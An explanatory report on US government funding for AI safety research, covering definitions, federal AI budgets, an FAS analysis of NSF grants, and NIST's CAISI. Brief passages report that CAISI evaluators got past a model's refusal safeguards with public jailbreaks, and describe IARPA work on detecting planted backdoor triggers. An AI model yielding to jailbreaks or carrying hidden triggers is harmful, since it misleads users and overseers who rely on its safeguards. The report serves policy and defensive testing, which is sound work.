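# Public funding for AI safety research, its share of AI research spending, and the precedents of encryption and airbag sensors

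## What counts as AI safety research, and what counts as AI research spending?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims mainly to prevent harmful or unintended behaviour by AI systems, rather than to make them more capable. It ranges from mathematical theory about how a system could acquire dangerous goals to stress tests of self-driving software. Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations all fund it. Advocates of more government funding often argue that US federal research made technology safer in two earlier cases, encryption and the crash sensors in airbags.

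How much governments now spend on AI safety research is harder to find out than it should be. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic computer science, had published no overview of its spending on this research when the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science-policy think tank, went through its grants for *Trust Issues*. Anyone who wants to calculate safety's share of AI research spending has to estimate both the safety spending and the total, and people define both differently.

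### How wide is "safety"?

The narrowest common definition of AI safety research covers only research on the risk that advanced AI systems will pursue goals their developers never intended or escape human control. Much of this work is called alignment, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes as developing systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". The institute's grant fund, the Alignment Project, supports one project that clearly fits this definition. According to Stanford's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy will use his grant to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk.

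A wider definition adds robustness and assurance. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly on unfamiliar or deliberately hostile inputs, and assurance is the testing, measurement and evidence that justify confidence in it. Neither depends much on how advanced the system is. A car's camera that misreads a road sign half covered in snow, for example, has a robustness problem unrelated to its goals. In one robustness project, researchers at the University of Virginia set out to generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios in which self-driving software fails, and then to change the software so that the failures do not recur. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards for this and ten other projects under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which it ran with the charitable funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

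NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals, contains one of the few official written attempts to define the limits of safety research. It excluded work that makes a system safer mainly as a by-product of better scores on standard measures such as accuracy, as well as research on securing systems against adversaries. The second exclusion is a little surprising, because FAS counted resistance to adversarial inputs as a core part of robustness. A grant to stop doctored images from fooling a classifier would therefore count as safety research in the FAS tally but would have been ineligible for NSF's safety programme.

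The US government's usual category, "trustworthy AI", is wider still. It covers safety and robustness but also fairness, privacy and explainability. FAS took its version from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, whose list of traits runs from "valid and reliable" to "fair with harmful bias managed". The category includes, for example, the work of the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which NSF and NIST fund jointly. According to NIST (2023), the institute studies what trust in AI looks like, whether current technical solutions deserve it and which policies can sustain it, with particular attention to communities that AI developers have tended to ignore. Some of that work may well prevent harmful behaviour by AI systems, but much of it concerns who gets a say in their design.

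The totals depend on how broadly safety research is defined. University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) puts the TRAILS award at $20 million, the same amount NSF planned to spend on all of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems over two years. Including that one institute can double a total for safety grants. The label a funder uses doesn't reliably indicate its definition. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, uses the heading "trustworthy AI" for research on misalignment, which falls clearly within the narrowest definition.

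### Grants that do two things at once

Even if everyone agreed on how broadly to define AI safety research, some grants would be hard to classify, because the same research can make a system both safer and more capable.

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes another Alignment Project grant, to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. They work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, so a developer might be able to anticipate the result of training and steer it away from misaligned solutions, which is a safety aim. But the researchers will also test whether a change to the attention blocks of a transformer, the design behind most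 language models, makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, even AI companies with no interest in alignment will want it.

Many grants fund work that could make AI both safer and more useful. NSF gave the University of Massachusetts Amherst $599,969 to study what people's preferences mean when developers use them to train AI, a standard alignment technique. According to its abstract, the project, *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*, will also "practically improve AI systems". In the University of Illinois' *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, two researchers with a grant from NSF's safety programme count false and inconsistent answers as unsafe. This is reasonable, since a patient might act on a false answer, but a chatbot that makes fewer things up is also a better product.

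*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a paper on existential risk, recommends judging such cases by whether a project improves safety relative to capabilities, which can be checked by measuring its effect on general performance, such as accuracy on a standard image-recognition task. *Safetywashing* (2024) applies a similar idea to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. If scores on a "safety" benchmark rise and fall with general capability, more capable models will probably do better on it anyway, so a higher score is weak evidence of progress on safety in particular.

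This is a sensible test, but it needs results, which a person counting grants doesn't have. The FAS analysts worked from titles and abstracts. They gave each grant a primary purpose, and sometimes a secondary and a tertiary one, and admitted that many of their decisions were "judgment calls". Such counts measure what researchers said they intended to do. Defining AI safety research by its main aim has the same limitation, but it is still the workable definition because the public record contains researchers' stated intentions.

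### What goes underneath the fraction

Four quantities are often used as measures of "AI spending", but only research and development (R&D) is spending on research. R&D is the cost of producing new knowledge and turning it into new or better products, including salaries, experiments and computing time. Private AI investment is the money that investors put into AI companies, which may spend it on research or advertising, or keep it in the bank. Capital expenditure buys lasting assets such as data centres, which may be used mostly to serve customers. Revenue is what customers pay a company, so it is not spending by the company.

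A hypothetical company shows how much the choice of denominator matters. In one year it raises $20 billion from investors, earns $10 billion in revenue, and spends $12 billion in capital expenditure on data centres and $5 billion on research, including $100 million on safety. Safety spending is then 2% of research spending, 1% of revenue, about 0.8% of capital expenditure and 0.5% of the money raised. All four percentages are correct, so a critic of the company may choose to quote the smallest.

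AI's share of a government budget also depends on what each figure includes. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF asked for $4,863 million for fiscal year (FY) 2027, which runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. AI accounts for $655 million of that, or 13.5%. The total includes $900 million to build an icebreaking research ship for Antarctica, and without the ship AI's share would be 16.5%. NSF also counts education, workforce training and research infrastructure in the $655 million.

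Multi-year grants and private money in public programmes can cause two smaller errors. NSF committed the full Massachusetts grant at the start of a three-year project, so the grant adds about $600,000 to a count of that year's new awards, but about $200,000 a year to a count of work under way. The Alignment Project is a public programme, but its £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and further sums from other companies and foundations, so the full amount should not be counted as government spending.

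### From a law to a grant

Much of the confusion about US research funding figures arises because the money passes through several stages, and the amount differs at each.

Congress usually begins with an authorization, a law that permits a programme and suggests a sum but provides no money, so an authorization is not evidence of what the government spends. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years, an average of about $16 billion a year, but Congress did not provide that much. According to *TIP Was Sold as an Addition* (Widder, 2026), NSF's research account, the largest part of its budget, was $7,176.5 million in both FY2024 and FY2026.

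The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that Congress is supposed to pass every year. The president sends a budget request first, but Congress can ignore it. In *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, McKenzie (2026) reported in mid-November that Senate appropriators had proposed a modest increase for NSF for FY2027, while their House counterparts backed a 20% cut. The deadline was 11 December. The same bill funds NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and a different bill funds the Defense Department's research.

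The agency then has to award the money. NSF publishes a call for proposals, researchers apply, reviewers judge the applications on merit, and NSF chooses which to fund. For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, it expected to make about nine awards a year, of up to $800,000 for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million for larger ones, "subject to the availability of funds". Across all its programs in FY2025, NSF evaluated 38,047 proposals from universities and colleges and funded 7,506, or about one in five.

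An agency may not commit all of its appropriated money within the year. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) reported that NSF closed FY2026 with more than $1 billion unobligated, meaning not legally committed to anyone. NSF obligated $6.4 billion in research funds, down from $8.3 billion the year before. It has two years to spend its research appropriations, so the money is not necessarily lost. But researchers who applied in 2026 were competing for much less money than the appropriation suggested.

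The three agencies that matter most for AI safety do different jobs. NSF's 1950 mandate is "to promote the progress of science", which it does mainly by paying university researchers for work they propose. NIST employs its own scientists and specialises in measurement. Leech, Ferris and Scott (2019), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996–2017*, describe it as an "honest broker" that helps industry agree on how to measure the performance of new products. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) takes on riskier and more ambitious research intended for military or national-security use.

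FAS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* points out that agencies could fund safety research without a new law, by using their existing powers to redirect part of their AI budgets. In this way, a general programme, which has a broader purpose, can pay for safety work. The Massachusetts grant, for example, came from an NSF programme called Robust Intelligence. A dedicated programme, whose stated purpose is safety, is easier to find and count. FAS adds that a programme with its own authorization and appropriation is more stable and can outlast the officials who set it up.

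### Why public money at all?

The economic case for public funding of AI safety research rests on spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people other than those who paid for it. A company that works out how to detect a dangerous flaw in AI models bears the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to competitors who can copy the method and to members of the public who never buy its products. The company will therefore do less of this research than would be worthwhile for society. Leech and colleagues report a consensus among economists who study innovation that markets underinvest in research and development generally. That includes research into making AI more capable, so the case for treating safety differently also needs a reason to think safety research is more underfunded. Watney (2023), in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, offered Congress two reasons: companies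 naturally put less time into understanding how their models reach decisions than into finding commercial uses for them, and they tend to publicise the benchmarks that make their own models look good. FAS adds that it may be unclear who is liable for failures that emerge when many AI agents interact.

However, companies have their own reasons to make products safe, as FAS concedes even though it wants more public funding. A chatbot that gives bad service loses customers and a self-driving car that crashes brings lawsuits, so firms have a strong incentive to fix failures that people can see and trace back to them. On this view, the market neglects expensive basic research with no early payoff and harms that nobody can trace to a particular firm. Neither FAS nor Watney measures how large that gap is.

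A wider definition of safety includes more research that private firms are likely to fund without public help. The maker of a self-driving car has a strong commercial reason to pay for something like the Virginia stress tests, and an AI company has one to pay for research that reduces false answers. It is much harder to think of a customer for a mathematical model of catastrophic misalignment. With a wider definition, low public spending is therefore weaker evidence that safety research is neglected.

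## How much does the US government spend on AI research?

The US government budgeted about $4.2 billion for unclassified AI research and development in FY2025, or about $3.3 billion without the Defense Department. FY2025 is the latest year with a government-wide total that reflects what Congress enacted. Both figures come from adding up the tables in the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress by the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies.

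Two older figures are still in circulation: $2.98 billion for FY2024 and $3.3 billion for FY2025. They come from NSTC's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President’s FY2025 Budget* (2024). The first is what Congress enacted and the second is only what the president requested, so neither is a record of spending. They also go by the wrong name. NITRD, the federal computing-research programme that collects the data, describes them as "nondefense" investments, although the Army, the Navy and DARPA are all in the table. Without the Defense Department's offices, the figures fall to about $2.26 billion and $2.64 billion. (It is a coincidence that the old FY2025 request, with defence, matches the newer FY2025 figure without it.)

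The label made sense when NITRD published its first count, because defence agencies did not release details of their AI budgets. Federal Budget IQ (2019) reported a request of $973.5 million for civilian agencies alone. NITRD later added the defence research offices but kept the label.

### How agencies compile the total

Each year, agencies sort their computing research into 12 categories, one of which is AI. Research that is mainly about AI, such as machine learning or general methods for machine vision, goes in that category, which NITRD calls "core AI". Agencies also report their spending on AI research in the other 11 categories, which NITRD calls the "AI crosscut". For instance, research on robots goes under robotics, and most cybersecurity research goes under cybersecurity, even when AI is a large part of the work.

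For FY2024, core AI came to $2,237.0 million and the crosscut to $1,674.3 million, for a total of $3,911.3 million. About 43% of that total is AI that agencies identified within research on other subjects. The table gives the combined total for each of the main funders, in millions of dollars.

| Agency | FY2024, final budget | FY2025, estimate from enacted budget | FY2026, president's request |
|---|---|---|---|
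| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1,270.1 | 1,264.9 | 748.2 |
| NSF | 824.9 | 890.1 | 516.7 |
| Defense Department, including DARPA | 805.6 | 854.5 | 636.1 |
| Energy Department | 467.5 | 645.7 | 530.9 |
| NIST | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.1 |
| All others | 491.0 | 480.6 | 336.8 |
| **Total** | **3,911.3** | **4,191.3** | **2,822.8** |
| Total without the Defense Department | 3,105.7 | 3,336.8 | 2,186.7 |

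The largest funder is NIH, the medical research agency, and more than three quarters of its FY2024 figure is crosscut spending. The Energy Department's row includes the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, so even the total includes some military research.

None of the columns shows money paid out. NSTC labels the FY2024 figures "actual", but it defines them as final budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money, and an agency may commit less. No government-wide total seems to be public yet for FY2026 enacted funding or the FY2027 request.

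### Why the total is uncertain

In 2024, the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) put federal funding for AI research in FY2024 at $2.98 billion. In 2026, it put the figure for the same year at $3.91 billion. The later total includes one-off money that Congress provided outside the regular budget, which the earlier total left out, but this explains only a small part of the $934 million difference.

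A better explanation is that NIH probably counts a fixed percentage of some spending as AI, and at some point raised the percentage. One of the 12 categories is large-scale data management, where NIH does a lot of its computing research. AI made up 30.5% of NIH's spending in that category in all three years covered by the 2024 report, and 40.3% in all three years covered by the 2026 report. In a real portfolio of grants, the share would vary from year to year. NIH's FY2024 figure for the whole category grew by only about 1% between the two reports, but the amount counted as AI grew by a third, from $399.7 million to $535.2 million.

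Other agencies are much stricter. DARPA reported no AI inside its other categories for FY2024, although those categories included $677 million of electronics research and $185 million of cybersecurity research. DARPA may file everything involving AI under core AI, but the tables don't show whether DARPA and NIH would classify the same project the same way.

NSF has at least three official figures for its AI research funding in FY2024: $602.6 million in NSTC's 2024 report, $824.9 million in NSTC's 2026 report, and $635.7 million in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's own budget request. The president's FY2026 request would have raised this funding from its FY2024 level by 3%, to $655.2 million, by NSF's count, but cut it by 37%, to $516.7 million, by NSTC's latest count.

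Computing researchers have struggled for years to tell changes in AI research spending from changes in how agencies label it. The Computing Research Association (CRA 2022) noticed that NSF's reported AI spending had dropped by $28 million in FY2022, but could not tell whether NSF had cut research or relabelled it. In the same data, NIH's AI research was $551 million, and a year later the figure was $1,072 million. It would be surprising if NIH had really nearly doubled its AI research in one year.

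Comparisons between years are therefore only reasonable within a single report, and even then agencies may have changed what they include. NSTC's estimate of non-defence AI research spending in FY2024 rose by 37% between its two reports, long after Congress had settled that year's budget. Such totals are accurate enough to distinguish $3 billion from $30 billion, but not to show whether spending grew by 5% last year.

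### What agencies do not count

The most obvious omission is secret research. NITRD reports only unclassified investments, according to NSTC's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024). The National Security Agency and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, take part in the programme, but neither has a line in the budget tables. Their spending could be large, but there is no way to estimate it from public records.

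The crosscut also omits some unclassified work. The Transportation Department has research on robotics and autonomous systems but does not report its funding in that category. Agencies look for AI within their computing research, so the crosscut includes some AI in medical and energy research, but only where an agency has classified that research as computing. If NIH paid for a hospital trial of an AI diagnostic tool and classified it as cancer research rather than computing, the money would not appear.

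Congress sometimes also provides money outside the annual appropriations. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, lists two such sums from the July 2025 budget law: $150 million for the Energy Department to prepare scientific data for use by AI, and $115 million for its nuclear security agency to speed up its work with AI. NSTC's notes on one-off funding list none for the Energy Department, so the total probably omits both sums.

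The biggest recent announcement came in July 2026, when the White House promised more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, an effort to use AI in scientific research. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), more than 15 agencies will contribute grants, datasets and research facilities, but the announcement has no breakdown by agency or year. Much of the work uses AI to study other subjects, such as the causes of childhood cancer, and isn't research on AI. The money may not be new either, since White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Adding $5 billion to the annual total would therefore be a mistake.

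### Proposed cuts and enacted budgets

The president has twice asked Congress to cut NSF by more than half, and Congress refused the first time. For FY2026 the White House requested $3.9 billion for the agency. The White House also said Congress should keep funding for AI and quantum research at current levels, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion, about 1% less than the year before. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) says Congress largely rejected, or at least softened, the cuts to education and research proposed for FY2026.

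The drop in the table from $4.2 billion in FY2025 to $2.8 billion in FY2026 was proposed, not actual, and it probably overstates the intended cut. NSTC explains that agencies usually spend more than they requested in high-priority fields, because they receive more good research proposals than they planned for. Comparing one year's budget with the next year's request therefore tends to show a drop even when nobody intends one.

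For FY2027 the president again requested about $4 billion for NSF, not counting the Antarctic ship. The request would cut the budget of NSF's computing directorate, which funds most academic computer science, by 63%, from $932.7 million in FY2025 to $346.3 million. NSF has not published an enacted FY2026 figure for the directorate, so it is unclear whether its budget has already changed. NSF estimated that it would fund 7% of competitive proposals under the request, instead of 18%.

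NSF requested $655.2 million for AI in FY2027, the same as in its FY2026 request. The House Science Committee notes that this is below the FY2025 plan, but the cut is much smaller than the one proposed for NSF's computing directorate.

Although NSF's total AI funding is steady, the kind of research it pays for may be changing. Compared with FY2024, the FY2026 request would cut the computing directorate's AI funding from $342.2 million to $284.5 million. It would raise the biology directorate's AI funding from $20 million to $50 million, and that of the geosciences programmes from about $2 million to $24 million. Biologists and geologists are more likely to use AI in their own fields than to study how it works or why it fails. If NSF divided its AI funding the same way in FY2027, AI would take up 82% of the computing directorate's remaining budget, leaving about $62 million for all other computer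 science.

NIST is one of the few agencies with an enacted AI figure for FY2026. Congress gave it $56 million, and the president requested $73 million for FY2027, mostly to expand CAISI. The White House also requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, according to *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026). Most of that would be capital expenditure, and researchers might use the machines for almost anything.

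Congress has not settled the FY2027 budget, but even the NSF cut that House appropriators backed is much smaller than the one the president proposed. An appropriation also no longer guarantees that researchers will get the money on time. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in grants that NSF had held up, and he said he wasn't aware of the details.

### The $32 billion target

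The best-known target for federal AI research spending comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress. In its 2021 final report, the commission recommended doubling non-defence funding for AI research and development every year until it reached $32 billion in FY2026, which implies $2 billion in FY2022.

The main argument for the target was competition with China. SCSP, a think tank that grew out of the commission, later made a similar argument (SCSP 2024). It said that American companies such as OpenAI and Google dominated the market, but that the Chinese government was trying to catch up by spending more on research, subsidising computing power and giving companies data.

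In May 2024 a bipartisan group of four senators, led by majority leader Chuck Schumer, revived the number in a roadmap for AI policy. They urged Congress to reach at least $32 billion a year for non-defence "AI innovation" as soon as possible. The roadmap was not a law, provided no money and dropped the commission's deadline. "AI innovation" is also a looser category than research and development, so Congress could have met the senators' target without meeting the commission's.

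Spending met neither goal. Non-defence AI research received about $3.1 billion in FY2024, when the commission's schedule called for $8 billion, and about $3.3 billion in FY2025, when it called for $16 billion. Funding was supposed to double between those years but grew by about 7%. For FY2026, the target year, the president requested about $2.2 billion, or 7% of the target. Congress rejected most of the cuts, so the enacted amount is probably closer to the FY2025 level, which would be about 10% of the target. Either way, the shortfall is between $28 billion and $30 billion.

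The problems with agencies' labelling make little difference to the shortfall. Even if agencies had overlooked half of their AI research, the FY2025 total would be about $6.7 billion, roughly a fifth of the target. Adding the whole $5 billion for the Genesis Mission to a single year would still leave spending more than $20 billion below the target.

But the target was so high that missing it is not strong evidence that the government neglects AI research. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) puts all federal research and development in FY2025, including defence, at $192.2 billion. Reaching the $32 billion target would have meant spending the equivalent of a sixth of that on non-defence AI alone. AI's actual share, including defence, was about 2%.

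## How much of that federal money goes to safety?

Probably only a few per cent of federal AI research money goes to safety, although no federal agency publishes the figure. Programmes with safety or trustworthiness as their stated purpose are the easiest to count. They come to about $20 million a year at NSF, plus $10 million to $15 million for CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests advanced AI models. Together that is less than 1% of the roughly $4.2 billion a year the government budgets for AI research.

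General programmes also pay for safety work, but it is harder to find. NSTC's budget tables sort AI research by agency and by technical area, such as robotics or cybersecurity, and safety is not one of the areas. The best public estimate, from the FAS study of NSF grants, is that robustness and safety received about 6% of the AI money from NSF's computing directorate.

### What FAS found in NSF's grants

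FAS looked at grants the directorate made from FY2018 to FY2022. Its analysts searched NSF's public award database for terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "reinforcement learning", and found about 1,000 grants for each year. They kept the search broad to avoid missing AI grants, so it also returned many that had little to do with AI. They then drew 100 abstracts at random from each year, removed those not about AI, and sorted the rest by hand.

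FAS used six categories. Two had nothing to do with trustworthiness. "Capabilities" covered research that makes AI better at some task, and "applications" covered research that uses existing AI techniques to study something else, such as rainfall. The other four made up FAS's definition of trustworthy AI.

| Category | An example of a project that would fit | Share of the directorate's AI money |
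|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Training data that teaches a vision model useful patterns instead of accidental ones | About 6% |
| Interpretability | Working out which features of a résumé change the score a hiring algorithm gives it | About 2% |
| Fairness | Removing racial or gender bias from a model | About 2% |
| Privacy | An algorithm that lets a model learn without using private data | Under 1% in FY2018, over 6% in FY2022 |
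| **All four** | | **Usually 10% to 15%** |

The combined share showed no clear trend over the five years. These figures count each grant only under its primary purpose. When FAS also included grants with trustworthiness as a secondary or tertiary aim, the share rose to about 18% of the money.

The 6% figure is the closest match to AI safety research as a field, but it doesn't measure alignment research, which is work on systems that pursue the wrong goals. FAS had no separate category for that work, and its robustness and safety category mostly covered research on systems that fail on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. The share for alignment alone must therefore have been smaller than 6%, and it could have been close to zero.

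On the other hand, the denominator is very broad. It includes applications of AI in other sciences, and FAS counted general resources such as university computing clusters as capabilities research. If applications and clusters took up a third of the money, for example, robustness and safety would be 9% of the rest. That may be a fairer measure of how researchers who study AI itself divide their time.

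### How reliable is the 6%?

The 6% estimate rests on a small number of grants. FAS's write-up doesn't give the number of AI grants among the 500 abstracts, but if half were about AI, 6% of those 250 would be 15 grants.

The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion and n is the sample size. Here it is √(0.06 × 0.94/250), or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true share is probably between 3% and 9%. With 150 AI grants in the sample, the margin would be nearly four points, and with 400 it would be a little over two.

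The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats all grants as the same size. FAS was estimating shares of money, which a single large award can shift. If the standard deviation of grant sizes equaled the average grant, the margin of error would grow by about 40%, and the range would be roughly 2% to 10%.

Figures for single years are much less certain. With 50 AI grants a year, 6% is three grants, and the 95% range runs from about 1% to 17%. The lack of a trend is therefore weak evidence that the share stayed flat. Even if NSF had raised the share for trustworthy AI from 10% to 20% over the five years, a sample this small would probably not have shown a statistically significant rise.

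The same problem affects the one trend FAS found. On the same assumption, the growth in privacy research could reflect about three grants in FY2022 and none in FY2018. If the true share had not changed, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance of all three falling in the later year. The growth is a little more believable than those odds alone would make it, because it began around FY2020 and so didn't depend only on the final year.

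FAS did not expect the proportions to change much if it doubled or tripled the sample. That seems right for the five-year averages. The true share could easily be 4% or 8% instead of 6%, but it is very unlikely to be 1% or 20%.

### What an abstract can hide

A bigger sample would not fix sorting errors. NSF's database doesn't include full applications, so if a researcher devoted a third of a proposal to safety testing but left it out of the abstract, FAS would have missed it. FAS could also have counted projects that involve little safety work, because researchers know that reviewers like to hear about reliability and can easily add a sentence about robustness.

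Grants with several aims also distort the figures, because FAS had no way to divide the money among those aims. A hypothetical $1 million grant to build a better image classifier, with a small part of the work on robustness, would add nothing to the 6% but the whole $1 million to the 18%. For grants like this, the 6% therefore includes too little safety money and the 18% too much.

The search terms probably also missed some relevant research on software assurance, which is older than the current interest in AI. For example, a computer scientist who proves that a drone's control software can't steer it into a building may never use the words "machine learning" or "AI".

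Finally, FAS doesn't report having two people classify the same grants independently, which is the standard way to check how much a result depends on who did the classifying. FAS asked readers to treat its numbers as a first estimate, and it published its classification of each grant, so anyone who disagrees with a decision can change it and recalculate.

### The count is out of date

The sample's age is now a more serious limitation. FY2022 ended on 30 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so none of the grants in the sample could have been a response to chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people, or to AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. FAS recommended that NSF concentrate on making large models such as GPT-4 more reliable, but GPT-4 did not exist when NSF made the grants.

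Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. The share could have risen because far more researchers now work on language model safety and NSF started new programmes in 2023. It could also have fallen as NSF put more of its AI money into other sciences.

NSF says its computing directorate put $342.2 million into AI in FY2024. If the 6% still held, it would come to about $21 million of that, or about $10 million to $31 million with the simpler margin of error.

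### NSF's dedicated programmes

FAS also estimated that NSF's programmes specifically for trustworthy AI received about $20 million a year, or about 2.5% of the nearly $800 million that went to all of its AI research. This is consistent with the grant study's 10% to 15%, because most of that share came through general programmes such as Robust Intelligence, which the $20 million leaves out. The denominators also differ, since the $800 million covers all of NSF and the grant study covered only the computing directorate.

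FAS named three programmes. The first was Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, which NSF ran with Amazon. The second was TRAILS, the trustworthy-AI institute led by the University of Maryland. Its $20 million award comes to about $4 million a year over the five years for which NSF normally funds its AI institutes. The third was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with $20 million planned over two years, or $10 million a year.

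Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was the only one of the three mainly about safety. It asked researchers to design systems they could show to be safe, by mathematical proof or by testing, even in unforeseen situations. It amounted to about 1.3% of NSF's spending on AI research, but some of the money came from charitable funders, so the government's own contribution to dedicated safety research at NSF was smaller.

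The NSF funding was also temporary. NSF planned only two rounds of awards, in 2023 and 2024, and it is unclear whether anything has replaced them. Since NSF grants of this kind usually last about three years, most of the projects will probably finish by the end of 2027. TRAILS should continue into 2028, but only part of its research is about safety.

The figure of $20 million a year therefore applies to around 2023. Without a successor to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF's spending on dedicated programmes is probably well below that now. General programmes may still be funding as much safety research as before, or more, but someone would have to read the abstracts again to find out.

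### Defence and intelligence research

DARPA, which has run several programmes on robustness and assurance, is probably the largest omission from these figures. Assured Autonomy, which began in 2017, looked for ways to guarantee that vehicles controlled by machine learning would stay within safe limits. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception developed defences against inputs designed to fool AI systems, such as doctored images, and released its testing tools to the public. A newer programme, SABER, assembles teams to attack military AI systems and find their weaknesses.

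NSTC's tables don't list these programmes separately, so the government-wide total doesn't show what they cost. But they are unlikely to be small. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, compares a budget of $84 million to a medium-sized DARPA project. A four-year project of that size would cost $21 million a year, about as much as all of NSF's dedicated programmes combined. A complete count of federal safety research could easily be double the visible total.

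How much of DARPA's work counts as safety research depends on whether safety includes defence against adversaries. Some of the methods would work just as well in a civilian car or hospital, while others may be useful only to an army.

IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI on detecting hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model. Detecting whether a model has been trained to misbehave in particular circumstances is a closely related problem. IARPA's spending isn't in the public budget tables, so the government-wide total doesn't include TrojAI.

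### What CAISI's budget really is

CAISI is the part of the government most clearly devoted to testing advanced AI. Published figures for its FY2026 budget range from $10 million to $55 million. The best figure is about $10 million from Congress, or $15 million including a loan.

The $55 million figure comes from a misreading of the explanatory statement that accompanied the spending act. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the relevant passage. Congress set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for all of NIST's AI research and measurement work, and allowed "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI. Calling $55 million CAISI's budget therefore overstates it about fivefold.

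The explanatory statement is not part of the act, but section 4 of the act gives it the same effect on the allocation of funds as a House–Senate conference committee report (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the act on 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The Institute for Progress's figure of $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan for FY2025 and FY2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The government approved the loan for a narrower purpose, mainly developing tests and safeguards for AI models that could be misused, but this is close enough to CAISI's work that including it seems reasonable. Because the loan is not a permanent part of the budget, $15 million is a poor guide to what CAISI can spend in later years.

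NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a slightly different base for CAISI, $11 million, and requests $16 million more, for a total of $27 million in FY2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) puts the total at $28 million. The extra million is probably an adjustment for inflation. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million, but $0.9 million of that only covers higher costs. Gates and Szakal appear to have credited CAISI with the full $17 million.

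The rest of NIST's AI budget, about $45 million in FY2026, pays for research on measuring the performance, reliability and security of AI systems. A broad definition of safety would include this as assurance research. Counting all of it would raise the total for visible programmes from about $35 million to about $80 million a year, still less than 2% of federal AI research.

NIST has also been slow to use the money. Congress gave it $51 million for AI in FY2025, but it committed only $38.2 million that year, according to NIST's tables. It planned to catch up in FY2026 by committing $70 million, including leftover money. The tables don't list CAISI separately.

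### What CAISI does with it

The Commerce Department announced the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) describes its first year. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It cannot require this access, so its testing depends on companies continuing to cooperate.

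The institute published its first test in November 2024, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It measured the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and compared them with those of an earlier version and two OpenAI models. It also tested the safeguards meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests. Researchers got past them with jailbreaks, or prompts designed to defeat safeguards, that were already public. A month later the institute published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which did better than the comparison models in some areas and worse in others.

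The test of the safeguards is a good example of assurance because it produced evidence, from someone other than the developer, that a particular protection didn't work. The capability tests are less clearly safety research. Knowing that a model is better at biology may help officials prepare for misuse, but it doesn't make the model safer.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025 and gave it a mandate more focused on national security and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress. Its tasks now include advising officials on how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones and representing American interests in international standards bodies. Most definitions of safety work would include searching a Chinese model for hidden backdoors, but not estimating China's position in the AI race.

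The FY2027 request shows the same mixture. NIST would spend $11 million of the $16 million increase on rapid tests of American and foreign models for weaknesses, security threats and general performance. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations that promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". Some of that research may be about safety, but little in the description suggests it. CAISI's budget is therefore an upper limit on its spending on safety research, even if capability tests count as safety research.

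The increase would add 34 positions, including scientists to run evaluations and two senior specialists in cyberattacks. It is the only programme increase NIST requested for FY2027. The request would cut NIST's quantum research by 32% from its inflation-adjusted level and its biotechnology research by 35%.

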